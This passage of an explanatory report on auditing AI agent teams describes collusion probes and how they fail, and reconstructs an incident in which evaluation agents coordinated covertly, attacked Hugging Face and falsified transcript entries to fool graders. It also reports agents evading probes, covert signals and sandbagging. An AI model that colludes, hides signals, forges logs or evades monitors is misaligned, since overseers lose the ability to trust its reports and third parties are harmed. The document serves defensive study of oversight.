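Here p₁(x) is how probable the observed scores x are if the agents collude, and p₀(x) is how probable they are if none do. Suppose honest agents' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. A score of 2 is then about 7.4 times as probable for a colluder as for an honest agent.

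If both distributions are known exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more collusion than the likelihood ratio test. But the auditor does not know which agents are colluding or how far collusion raises the scores. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, each with its own p₁. The auditor can calculate the ratio for every group and every size of increase and use the largest, which is called the generalised likelihood ratio, or average the ratios over all the groups.

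Rose and colleagues show that the generalised ratio reduces to simple rules under simple assumptions. If only one member of the group stands out, the auditor should look at the highest score, a rule they call Peak Suspicion. If exactly two of four agents collude and both scores rise by the same amount, the auditor should subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. They call this Deception Split. The two rules can disagree, as these invented scores show:

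| | Scores of the four agents | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2.0, 1.8, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Run B | 2.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Peak Suspicion ranks run B as more suspicious, while Deception Split ranks run A higher. Run A is the better candidate for collusion if colluders tend to raise each other's scores, but run B is the better candidate if only one colluder reveals itself.

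Rose and colleagues know of no uniformly most powerful test, meaning one that is at least as good as every other for all group sizes and signal strengths. They think one is unlikely to exist, though they do not prove this. The best way to combine an agent's scores over time also depends on the signal. Taking the highest score so far works better for rare but strong signals, while adding the scores up works better for weak but constant ones.

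Both derivations also assume that the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed. Agents in one conversation read the same messages, so their scores probably aren't independent. Rose and colleagues therefore compared the two rules with three others by experiment. One of these, Activation Alignment, ignores the probe and measures how similar the agents' hidden states are. The other two are classifiers trained on whole runs.

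### The NARCBench results

Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three environments:

- **Core** has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, law and finance. Four agents discuss a choice in public and then vote.
- **Transfer** has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. In the code review, one colluder submits a program with a security flaw and another praises it while criticising only its style.
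- **Stego** is the blackjack game, played 20 times with colluders and 20 times without.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes only on Core, then tested them on the other two without further training. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random colluding run above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The table shows the worst and best of the five rules for each model:

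| Model | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The best rule reached 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game for every model, but an auditor would not know in advance which rule that was. The best rule for GPT-OSS-20B was Activation Alignment, which did no better than guessing on Transfer with Qwen3-32B. The Transfer figures for GPT-OSS-20B cover only three of the six tasks, because its agents refused to collude or failed to collude properly in the other three.

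Text monitors struggled with the card game unless they were told what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when told only to watch for anything suspicious. With examples from the committee discussions, which is roughly what the probes had, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games and raised no false alarms. With examples of card-counting codes, it caught all 20 without a false alarm, so the messages did contain the evidence.

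Every colluder in NARCBench has instructions to collude. To test whether the probes also detect uninstructed collusion, Rose and colleagues used a task from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a limit on message length stops them from sending enough information to check it. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, and three of the five rules did no better than guessing. In a second test, agents could share a forbidden solution on a message board, and AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. Only four agents posted one, so these figures are weak evidence.

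The agents wrote down reasoning that suggested collusion in only two of the 229 rounds of the approval task. In the other rounds they may just have been careless, so a probe for deliberate collusion might be correct if it doesn't flag those rounds.

### Scoring before the vote

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that results like these overstate what the detectors can do. They reused the 50 committee scenarios to generate 2,500 discussions among three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, up to seven of them colluding, and added 1,476 code reviews as a second task. They identify three pitfalls from this data.

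First, the data given to a detector may reveal the outcome. If researchers count collusion as successful when all the colluders vote for their target, every successful run contains votes for the target, while honest runs rarely do. A rule that flagged any run with such a vote reached an AUROC of 0.990 without examining the agents, but it detected nothing before the vote. Two language models that read the discussions also did worse before the vote, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

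Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues say they averaged the hidden states over the three discussion rounds in Core and used only the final responses in the other two environments. Either way, the remedy is to score every attempt, successful or not, before the outcome is known. When attempts were scored this way, the published NARCBench probe caught 7% of them at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs.

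### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

The second, more serious pitfall is that a probe can tell colluders from honest agents by detecting the secret instruction that only colluders have in their prompts, whatever they decide to do about it. Rose and colleagues tried to guard against this by varying the wording and keeping the instruction out of the final user prompt, but it remained in the colluders' system prompts, which the models still read. The researchers also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had the instruction, so this check could not show whether the main probe was detecting it.

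Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and private invitation to collude as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by the published method distinguished colluders from these refusers no better than chance (AUROC 0.46).

They then trained a new probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the probe could have been detecting the note about refusing. To test this, they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again. AUROC fell to 0.61.

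The fall was smaller elsewhere, with the same test giving 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B, so most but not all of the signal comes from the instruction. Removing text also makes the inputs unlike those the probe was trained on, which could explain part of the fall.

In some runs, the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders acted on the instruction.

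A different kind of detector had the same problem. AcMAS, from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), averages the final-layer hidden states of agents that are behaving normally and flags any agent whose state points in a sufficiently different direction from that average. Xu and colleagues tested it on teams in which an attacker had compromised some agents, for example through a harmful prompt or planted memories. When all agents worked in fixed rounds, it achieved an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for methods based on who communicates with whom.

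The code for AcMAS is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version of its detection step. It flagged these shares of agents:

| Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Honest agents with a private instruction to compare notes | 76% |
| Honest agents with no special instruction | 19% |

Flagging agents that refuse can be useful, because a company would want to know that its agent had received a malicious instruction even if the agent ignored it. But the third row suggests that the detector responds to almost any unusual instruction. AcMAS also tries to repair the agents it flags by moving their hidden states towards the normal average, so it would interfere with many that were behaving well.

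Researchers can also test whether simpler clues distinguish colluders from other agents. Mohsin and Rahman found that message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. The same four features separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.54, which is close to chance.

### How much the public messages contain

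Researchers often present probes as better than monitors that read text. The third pitfall is to assume that these monitors read badly, when the text may contain no sign of collusion. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman estimated how well any reader of the public messages could do by labelling which option each message supported, then training a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86%. But only the probe had access to activations that reflected the secret instruction, so the comparison mostly measures the value of that access.

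In other settings, the agents' text contains more evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to the original designers' recorded runs of the approval task, in which the agents colluded without being told to. The probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Auditors should therefore also try a text monitor, which takes little compute.

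### Free choices and goals in the weights

To test whether activations reflect an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman instructed another set of agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. By the broader of two definitions, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. Both groups had received the instruction, so a probe trained to separate them cannot rely on it.

This probe separated agents who joined from those who refused with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe. Some trace of the decision therefore remains. However, the probe's worst false alarms were honest agents who had agreed in private to work together, so it may partly detect agreement rather than deceit.

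They also tested the reverse case, where agents have the goal but no instruction. They trained one copy of the model on the replies of colluders, with the secret instruction deleted, and another on the replies of honest agents who coordinated. Both copies then received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, and those on the second never did. The probe trained with refusers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices scored 0.93.

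This suggests that probes can detect a goal that appears in no prompt. But training on colluders' replies may also have left traces of their style in the weights, and the test covered only ten scenarios. Despite the high AUROC, the probes also made many errors at the threshold set on earlier data. The one that scored 0.995 flagged every run with colluders, but also 21% of the runs with the honestly trained copy. The other raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

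No single comparison isolates the decision to collude:

| Comparison | AUROC | What the probe could be detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents, as in NARCBench Core | 1.00 | The instruction, the goal or the decision |
| Colluders and refusers, with the full prompt | 1.00 | The note about refusing, the goal or the decision |
| Colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed | 0.61 or 0.73 | Only differences in what the agents wrote |
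| Free choosers who joined and who refused | 0.98 | The decision, or something that goes with it |
| Goal trained into the weights, and honest training | 0.995 or 0.93 | The goal, the decision or a trace of the training text |

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mainly detecting an active goal to collude that the agent has not rejected. The probes would still be useful when an attacker has planted an instruction that the company cannot see.

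The invoice team has no such instruction, and nothing shows that its agents represent their convention as collusion, so a ready-made probe might well miss it. The free-choice design is a better example for the auditor to follow. In the invented test results, when the checker's notes contained "terms as before", it approved half of the wrong drafts and rejected the other half. The auditor could train a probe to distinguish the approvals from the rejections. The phrase was present in both cases, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting it. Such a probe could be useful if the checker learned to open the invoice and the order without comparing them, because a log of opened documents would not reveal this.

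### False alarms in a million runs

A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, because collusion may be very rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs and collude in 100 of them. The best version of the free-choice probe has an AUROC of 0.91 and, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, catches 45% of attempts:

| | Runs | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 100 | 45% | 45 |
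| Honest | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 |

Only 45 of the 10,044 alarms are real, or about one in 223. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours and still miss 55 cases. In a test with equal numbers of colluding and honest runs, the same probe would look excellent because it would raise 45 real alarms for every false one.

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the probe misses more attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it catches 24 of the 100 attempts, misses the other 76, and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 43 is real.

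Even the stated false-alarm rate may not hold when a probe is moved to a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe trained with refusers between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4%, the million runs would produce about 40,000 false alarms. Auditors can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest runs of the new task, which requires no examples of collusion.

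Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many honest runs. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 for their figure at 0.1%, and even that many runs allow only about four false alarms at that rate. Rose and colleagues report that their best rule, using Llama-3.1-70B, caught 38% of the colluding runs in Transfer at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But that environment had at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would put the rate at nearly 3%.

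Agents that know about the monitor can be harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents about it and told the colluders to evade detection, the probe caught 55% of attempts at a fixed threshold, down from 87%. Most of the drop occurred because all the scores shifted downwards, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. These agents were only prompted to evade the probe, and agents trained to evade it might succeed more often.

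A weak alarm can still help an auditor decide where to look. A random run has a one in 10,000 chance of being collusive, and a flagged run is about 45 times as likely to be. The auditor can then run slower, more expensive tests on the flagged runs.

### Changing the internal states

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies collusion. To learn whether an internal state affects what the agents do, an auditor has to change it and watch the result, as with the forced price cuts and implanted plans in the pricing experiments.

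Mohsin and Rahman did this by removing the probe's direction d from the colluders' hidden states as they wrote. This lowered the share of runs in which collusion succeeded from 41% to 26%. When the researchers removed a random direction instead, the share was 43%, so the drop was not just caused by disturbing the model. The direction therefore contributes to collusion, but it is not enough to cause it. Adding it to agents that had refused did not make them collude, even when the researchers added so much that the text became garbled.

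The probe still flagged every edited run. An auditor who suppresses a direction should therefore judge success by the agents' behaviour rather than by whether the probe stops flagging runs.

### Swapping caches between questions

Causal tests are especially useful when agents exchange key-value caches, because there is no text to read. An improvement in accuracy does not prove that these caches carry the sender's thoughts, as developers often say they do, because the receiver might benefit from any well-formed cache.

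Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this on LatentMAS, a system that places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own. They ran each set of 500 questions in several versions:

- **True:** the receiver gets the cache for its own question.
- **Swapped:** it gets the cache for a different question from the same batch.
- **Zeroed:** every number in the cache is zero.
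- **Random:** the numbers are random, with the same average and spread as the real ones.

The swapped version is the most informative because the receiver gets the same caches as in the true version, but in a different order, so any difference in accuracy must come from whether each cache is paired with its own question.

In the first experiment, only the sender saw a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the true cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read a list without the information needed to answer the question, accuracy fell to between 23% and 25%, about the same as guessing.

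With swapped caches, accuracy fell further, to about 11%. In about 64% of cases, the receiver gave the answer that fitted the other question's list, so it was using the cache's content even when that content was wrong. The test gave similar results on five models from three families, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only about 85% with the true cache.

The second experiment used ordinary benchmark questions, which the receiver could answer alone. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks, the true cache beat the swapped one by at most 1.5 percentage points, and sometimes did slightly worse.

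Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The test requires evidence that the true difference lies between −2.8 and +2.8 points. They chose 2.8 because it was the average improvement that LatentMAS's developers had reported. All seven combinations passed. Two more with Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no advantage for the true cache but narrowly failed the test. Random caches reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy almost to zero, so the caches clearly affected the receiver.

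The medical questions show why an auditor should not rely on deletion alone. Qwen3-8B answered 75.2% of them correctly with the true cache and 74.8% with a swapped one, but only about 60.5% with a zeroed one. Almost any real cache would have worked about as well as the true one, but someone who had tried only zeroing might have concluded that the sender's thoughts about each question added nearly 15 points.

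A working channel does not guarantee that information gets through, even when the receiver needs it. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with made-up names on two other systems. In C2C, which translates caches between different models, the receiver did about equally well with true and swapped caches. In KVComm, which passes on only some layers, the receiver was right about 32% of the time with true caches and 23% with swapped ones. They tested only one configuration of each system, so others might do better.

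Swapping caches can also miss collusion. Suppose the invoice team's drafter and checker passed caches to each other, and the drafter signalled "skip the check" in every cache whenever the queue was long. Swapping caches between two invoices in that queue would replace one signal with another. The auditor could instead have the drafter process the same invoice twice, once with a long queue and once with a short one, and swap those two caches. The facts about the invoice would stay the same, so a change in the checker's approvals would suggest that the drafter had added something because of the queue.

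## Reconstructing coordination from logs after an incident

To swap caches or reword notes, an auditor must be able to run the system again. After an incident, the auditor may have only the records the agents left behind. The largest public attempt to work from such records concerns a July 2026 attack by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The incident

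While testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some began to communicate through shared infrastructure, where an unsanctioned message board formed. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using an earlier message board, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

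### The investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed scope was seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment between 26 June and 13 July, but almost all the records they saw date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's response.

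The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions, their results and the agent's written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI systems did most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

Reconstructing the coordination required both the board and the transcripts. The board contains what agents told one another but not what they did in response. Each transcript covers only one agent's actions, so it omits the reasoning of whoever wrote the messages that agent read.

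### Following messages from writer to reader

To find which agent wrote a message, the investigators had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that posted it. Finding which agents had acted on it was harder, because an agent that listed the board's contents might load thousands of messages and ignore nearly all of them. The investigators therefore had a model go through every transcript in sections and pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each section. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it. They then matched the messages read with the messages written.

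This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board contained, probably because the model included many that agents tried but failed to post. The result is therefore better for tracing influence than for counting messages.

The reconstruction showed a division of labour. One agent, PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace part of its name), sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

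The investigators could also trace how a convention spread. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had grown too long. After a third mailbox appeared, an agent inspected it and copied the pattern within minutes. An auditor who had only the messages could not tell copying from independent invention. In the transcripts, however, the last agent wrote that it was adopting a new convention, which shows that it was copying.

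The written reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. News reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. (They were mistaken, since OpenAI's version made no such check.)

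An agent's stated reason is weak evidence by itself, but some of PHASEONE[big]'s behaviour fits the reason it gave. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

### Reconstructing times

To establish which agents influenced which, an auditor needs to know the order in which they acted. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover all the missing timestamps in the time available.

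The investigators looked for steps where an agent saw the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they would date step 120 to 10:10. These estimates can be wrong because steps vary in length. One command may take 20 minutes and the next a second.

To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most hidden times had close neighbours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

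A timing error of a few minutes hardly affects a graph of activity by hour. It matters more when an agent copies another agent within seven minutes, and it could reverse the apparent order of two discoveries.

### Establishing identities

Agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Several agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages.

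Valid signatures can show that the same key signed two messages, but not which agent holds the key, because nobody checked identities when the agents published their keys. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying it.

The investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They resolved most of these doubts by tracing messages back to transcripts, since each transcript belongs to one run, whatever name the agent uses.

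OpenAI's own identifiers would have been better evidence, but it had given many agents the same login for the shared service, and a log that records only the login cannot tell those agents apart.

### Estimating what is missing

On the first two visits the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether this selection had found the relevant agents, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced the writers of 25%. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, since tracing misses some writers.

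OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, by searching for every agent that had touched the board in the relevant week. The investigators drew another 100 messages, leaving out fragments of files:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, or the agent whose script posted it, but not the moment of posting | 6 |
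| Found no agent | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown in the appendix adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

From this, METR concludes that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Both figures are reasonable but imprecise, because the sample was only 100. Finding 99 writers out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, and finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

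Some transcripts were missing their endings. In other cases, a reset had returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent expressed confusion at finding messages there that it had no record of sending.

Sampling the board can reveal missing transcripts, but to find conversations that took place elsewhere, the investigators had to search the transcripts for other channels. They found several, including files that agents exchanged through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copy of the board holds at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same service as the board, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because they showed contact with the board, so agents that communicated only through other channels could be missing from both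 the board and the transcripts. This is a practical side of Lampson's confinement problem, since people can log only the channels they have thought of.

### Records that agents can change

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain falsified entries, in which the recorded command or result differs from what happened. Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, which they believed would read their transcripts, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

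The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the AI search that produced it missed at least one case the investigators knew about from other evidence. A skilful forgery would also be harder to find than a clumsy one. The investigators argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to forgeries that left no trace, they would expect to see some intermediate attempts, and they saw none. This is a fair argument, but it depends on the same incomplete search.

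OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use, but METR reports falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the difference. Storage that agents cannot write to protects an entry only after it arrives, so an auditor should also ask which program wrote each log, where it ran, and whether an agent could have interfered with it before the entry was made.

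The copy of the board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think significant changes are unlikely but could not rule them out, because they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy was made.

### AI systems as readers of logs

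The investigators ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. A model read every section, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports for the investigators to check.

One search for agents that considered warning a human about the hacking found between three and six, none of which did. No person could have read all the transcripts in six days to find this out, but the search may have missed others.

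The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on how strictly a model interpreted the question. By one count, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser criteria gave about 50%. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so checking their work was also a large task.

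The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a routine diagnostic. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

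The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but do not claim they would have caught any.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well AI models could review agent logs that people had already labelled. With false alarms allowed on 5% of innocent logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well by cheating, and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which it hides what it can do. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs, though a different prompt might have worked. Having one company's model check another's work is therefore sensible but not always straightforward.

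Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching every case. An auditor can make the estimate by correcting for the known error rates:

> p = (f − e) / (c − e)

Here p is the true share of bad logs, f is the share of all logs the reader flags, c is the share of bad logs it flags, and e is the share of good logs it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. If c is 80% and e is 5%, the reader flags 80 bad logs and 495 good ones, or 5.75% of the total. The formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%, which is the true share, even though only about one in seven flagged logs contains sandbagging.

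When bad behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can more than double the estimate. Suppose 1% of the new logs are bad, and the reader's false-alarm rate on them is 6%, but the auditor assumes 5%. The reader flags 6.74% of the logs, and the auditor estimates that 2.3% are bad. If 40% were bad, the same mistake would give an estimate of 41%. AI readers should therefore be more reliable for establishing that most agents on the board joined an attack than for estimating how often a well-behaved team misbehaves.

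Most of the sandbagging in the test was also artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted those instructions from its reasoning. Each log was judged separately, so the test did not measure whether an AI reader can reconstruct a plan spread over several agents' logs.

### OpenAI's account and the terms of access

OpenAI investigated how the behaviour arose in training, which outsiders could not do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the message board partly to training that had taught models to collaborate through an official tool. Some agents went on to collaborate without the tool, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during one training run. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. This supports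 OpenAI's view that agents turned to one another when they were stuck.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so this may not be a fair test of how well it would catch the next incident.

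Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the technical report does not include the exact prompt, any code or any real messages from the board. Hugging Face's own report did include specific lines of code.

Critics of the outside inquiry objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and questions, could remove any non-public information, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back after another incident. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes it. METR also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

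The objections are stronger against the inquiry's omissions than against its findings. OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete, and the report contains much that embarrasses the company. But the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not test whether an agent would have joined the attack without a particular message. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

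### Records for the invoice team

To prepare for such an inquiry, the invoice company should give each agent its own login and have the software that stores the notes, drafts, invoices and orders record every time an agent reads or changes one. One server's clock should date all the entries, and the log should go directly to storage that no agent can write to. The company should also keep every version of the notes file, so that an auditor can see what it said when the checker read it.

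Suppose a wrong payment comes to light. The log might contain these entries (which are invented):

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Drafter | Adds "terms as before" to the notes, creating version 5,114 |
| 10:42:09 | Drafter | Creates draft 20,617 |
| 10:42:31 | Checker | Reads version 5,114 of the notes |
| 10:42:32 | Checker | Reads draft 20,617 |
| 10:42:33 | Checker | Approves draft 20,617 |

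The checker never opened the invoice or the order. The auditor can pull up every other approval the checker gave without opening either document and see which notes it had read just before. If "terms as before" appears in most of those notes and is rare elsewhere, the phrase is likely a signal.

This works only if the log covers reads as well as changes. Otherwise, most systems would record the approval but not show that the check was skipped. The log should also record the order in which drafts reach the checker, because the drafter could use that order as a signal instead. The convention formed during training, so the company also needs to keep the training logs if it wants to find out when the drafter first wrote the phrase and how the checker came to respond to it.

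## How far a finite set of tests can be trusted

Logs help an auditor explain a failure after it happens. Before deployment, the auditor more often has tests that found no failures and must decide how much that proves.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose a team fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to rule out every failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains solves

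> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%, so a team that handles 10,000 tasks a day could fail 100 times a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30,000 clean runs.

The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true rate is, a bound calculated this way is too low in at most 5% of audits. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this team has a true rate below 1%, since that chance would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe before the audit.

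The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 300 runs with no detected failure provide as much evidence as 240 runs with a perfect monitor, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1.25%.

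### Repeated scenarios

Suppose the 300 runs were 30 repeats of 10 scenarios. In the extreme case, the team either always fails on a given scenario or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the auditor has only ten observations. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, assuming the auditor drew the ten scenarios at random from real work.

Most cases lie between the extremes. A rough formula for the number of independent runs that the tests are worth is

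> n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 runs are worth 77, and the bound is just under 4%. The auditor cannot estimate ρ from clean results, because there are no failures to compare. New scenarios are therefore usually a better use of the budget than more repeats.

Published tests of agent teams are often small. In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues ran each of ten random versions of a task twice, and most of their other experiments used five versions. That can be enough to compare average scores, but five independent runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 45%.

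### Deployment that differs from the test

The bound covers only tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. Suppose all 300 of the invoice company's test runs were clean, but only 15 of them had a long queue. Those 15 runs alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% when the queue is long. If 30% of real invoices arrive when the queue is long, the team could be failing on 5.4% of all invoices. Probes have a similar weakness, since their false-alarm rates can rise on a new task.

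The best response is to draw test cases at random from recent real work and calculate a separate bound for each condition that might matter. These tests still don't cover conditions that nobody has met yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favours deploying in stages, monitoring the live system and renewing its authorisation regularly.

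### Teams that change after the test

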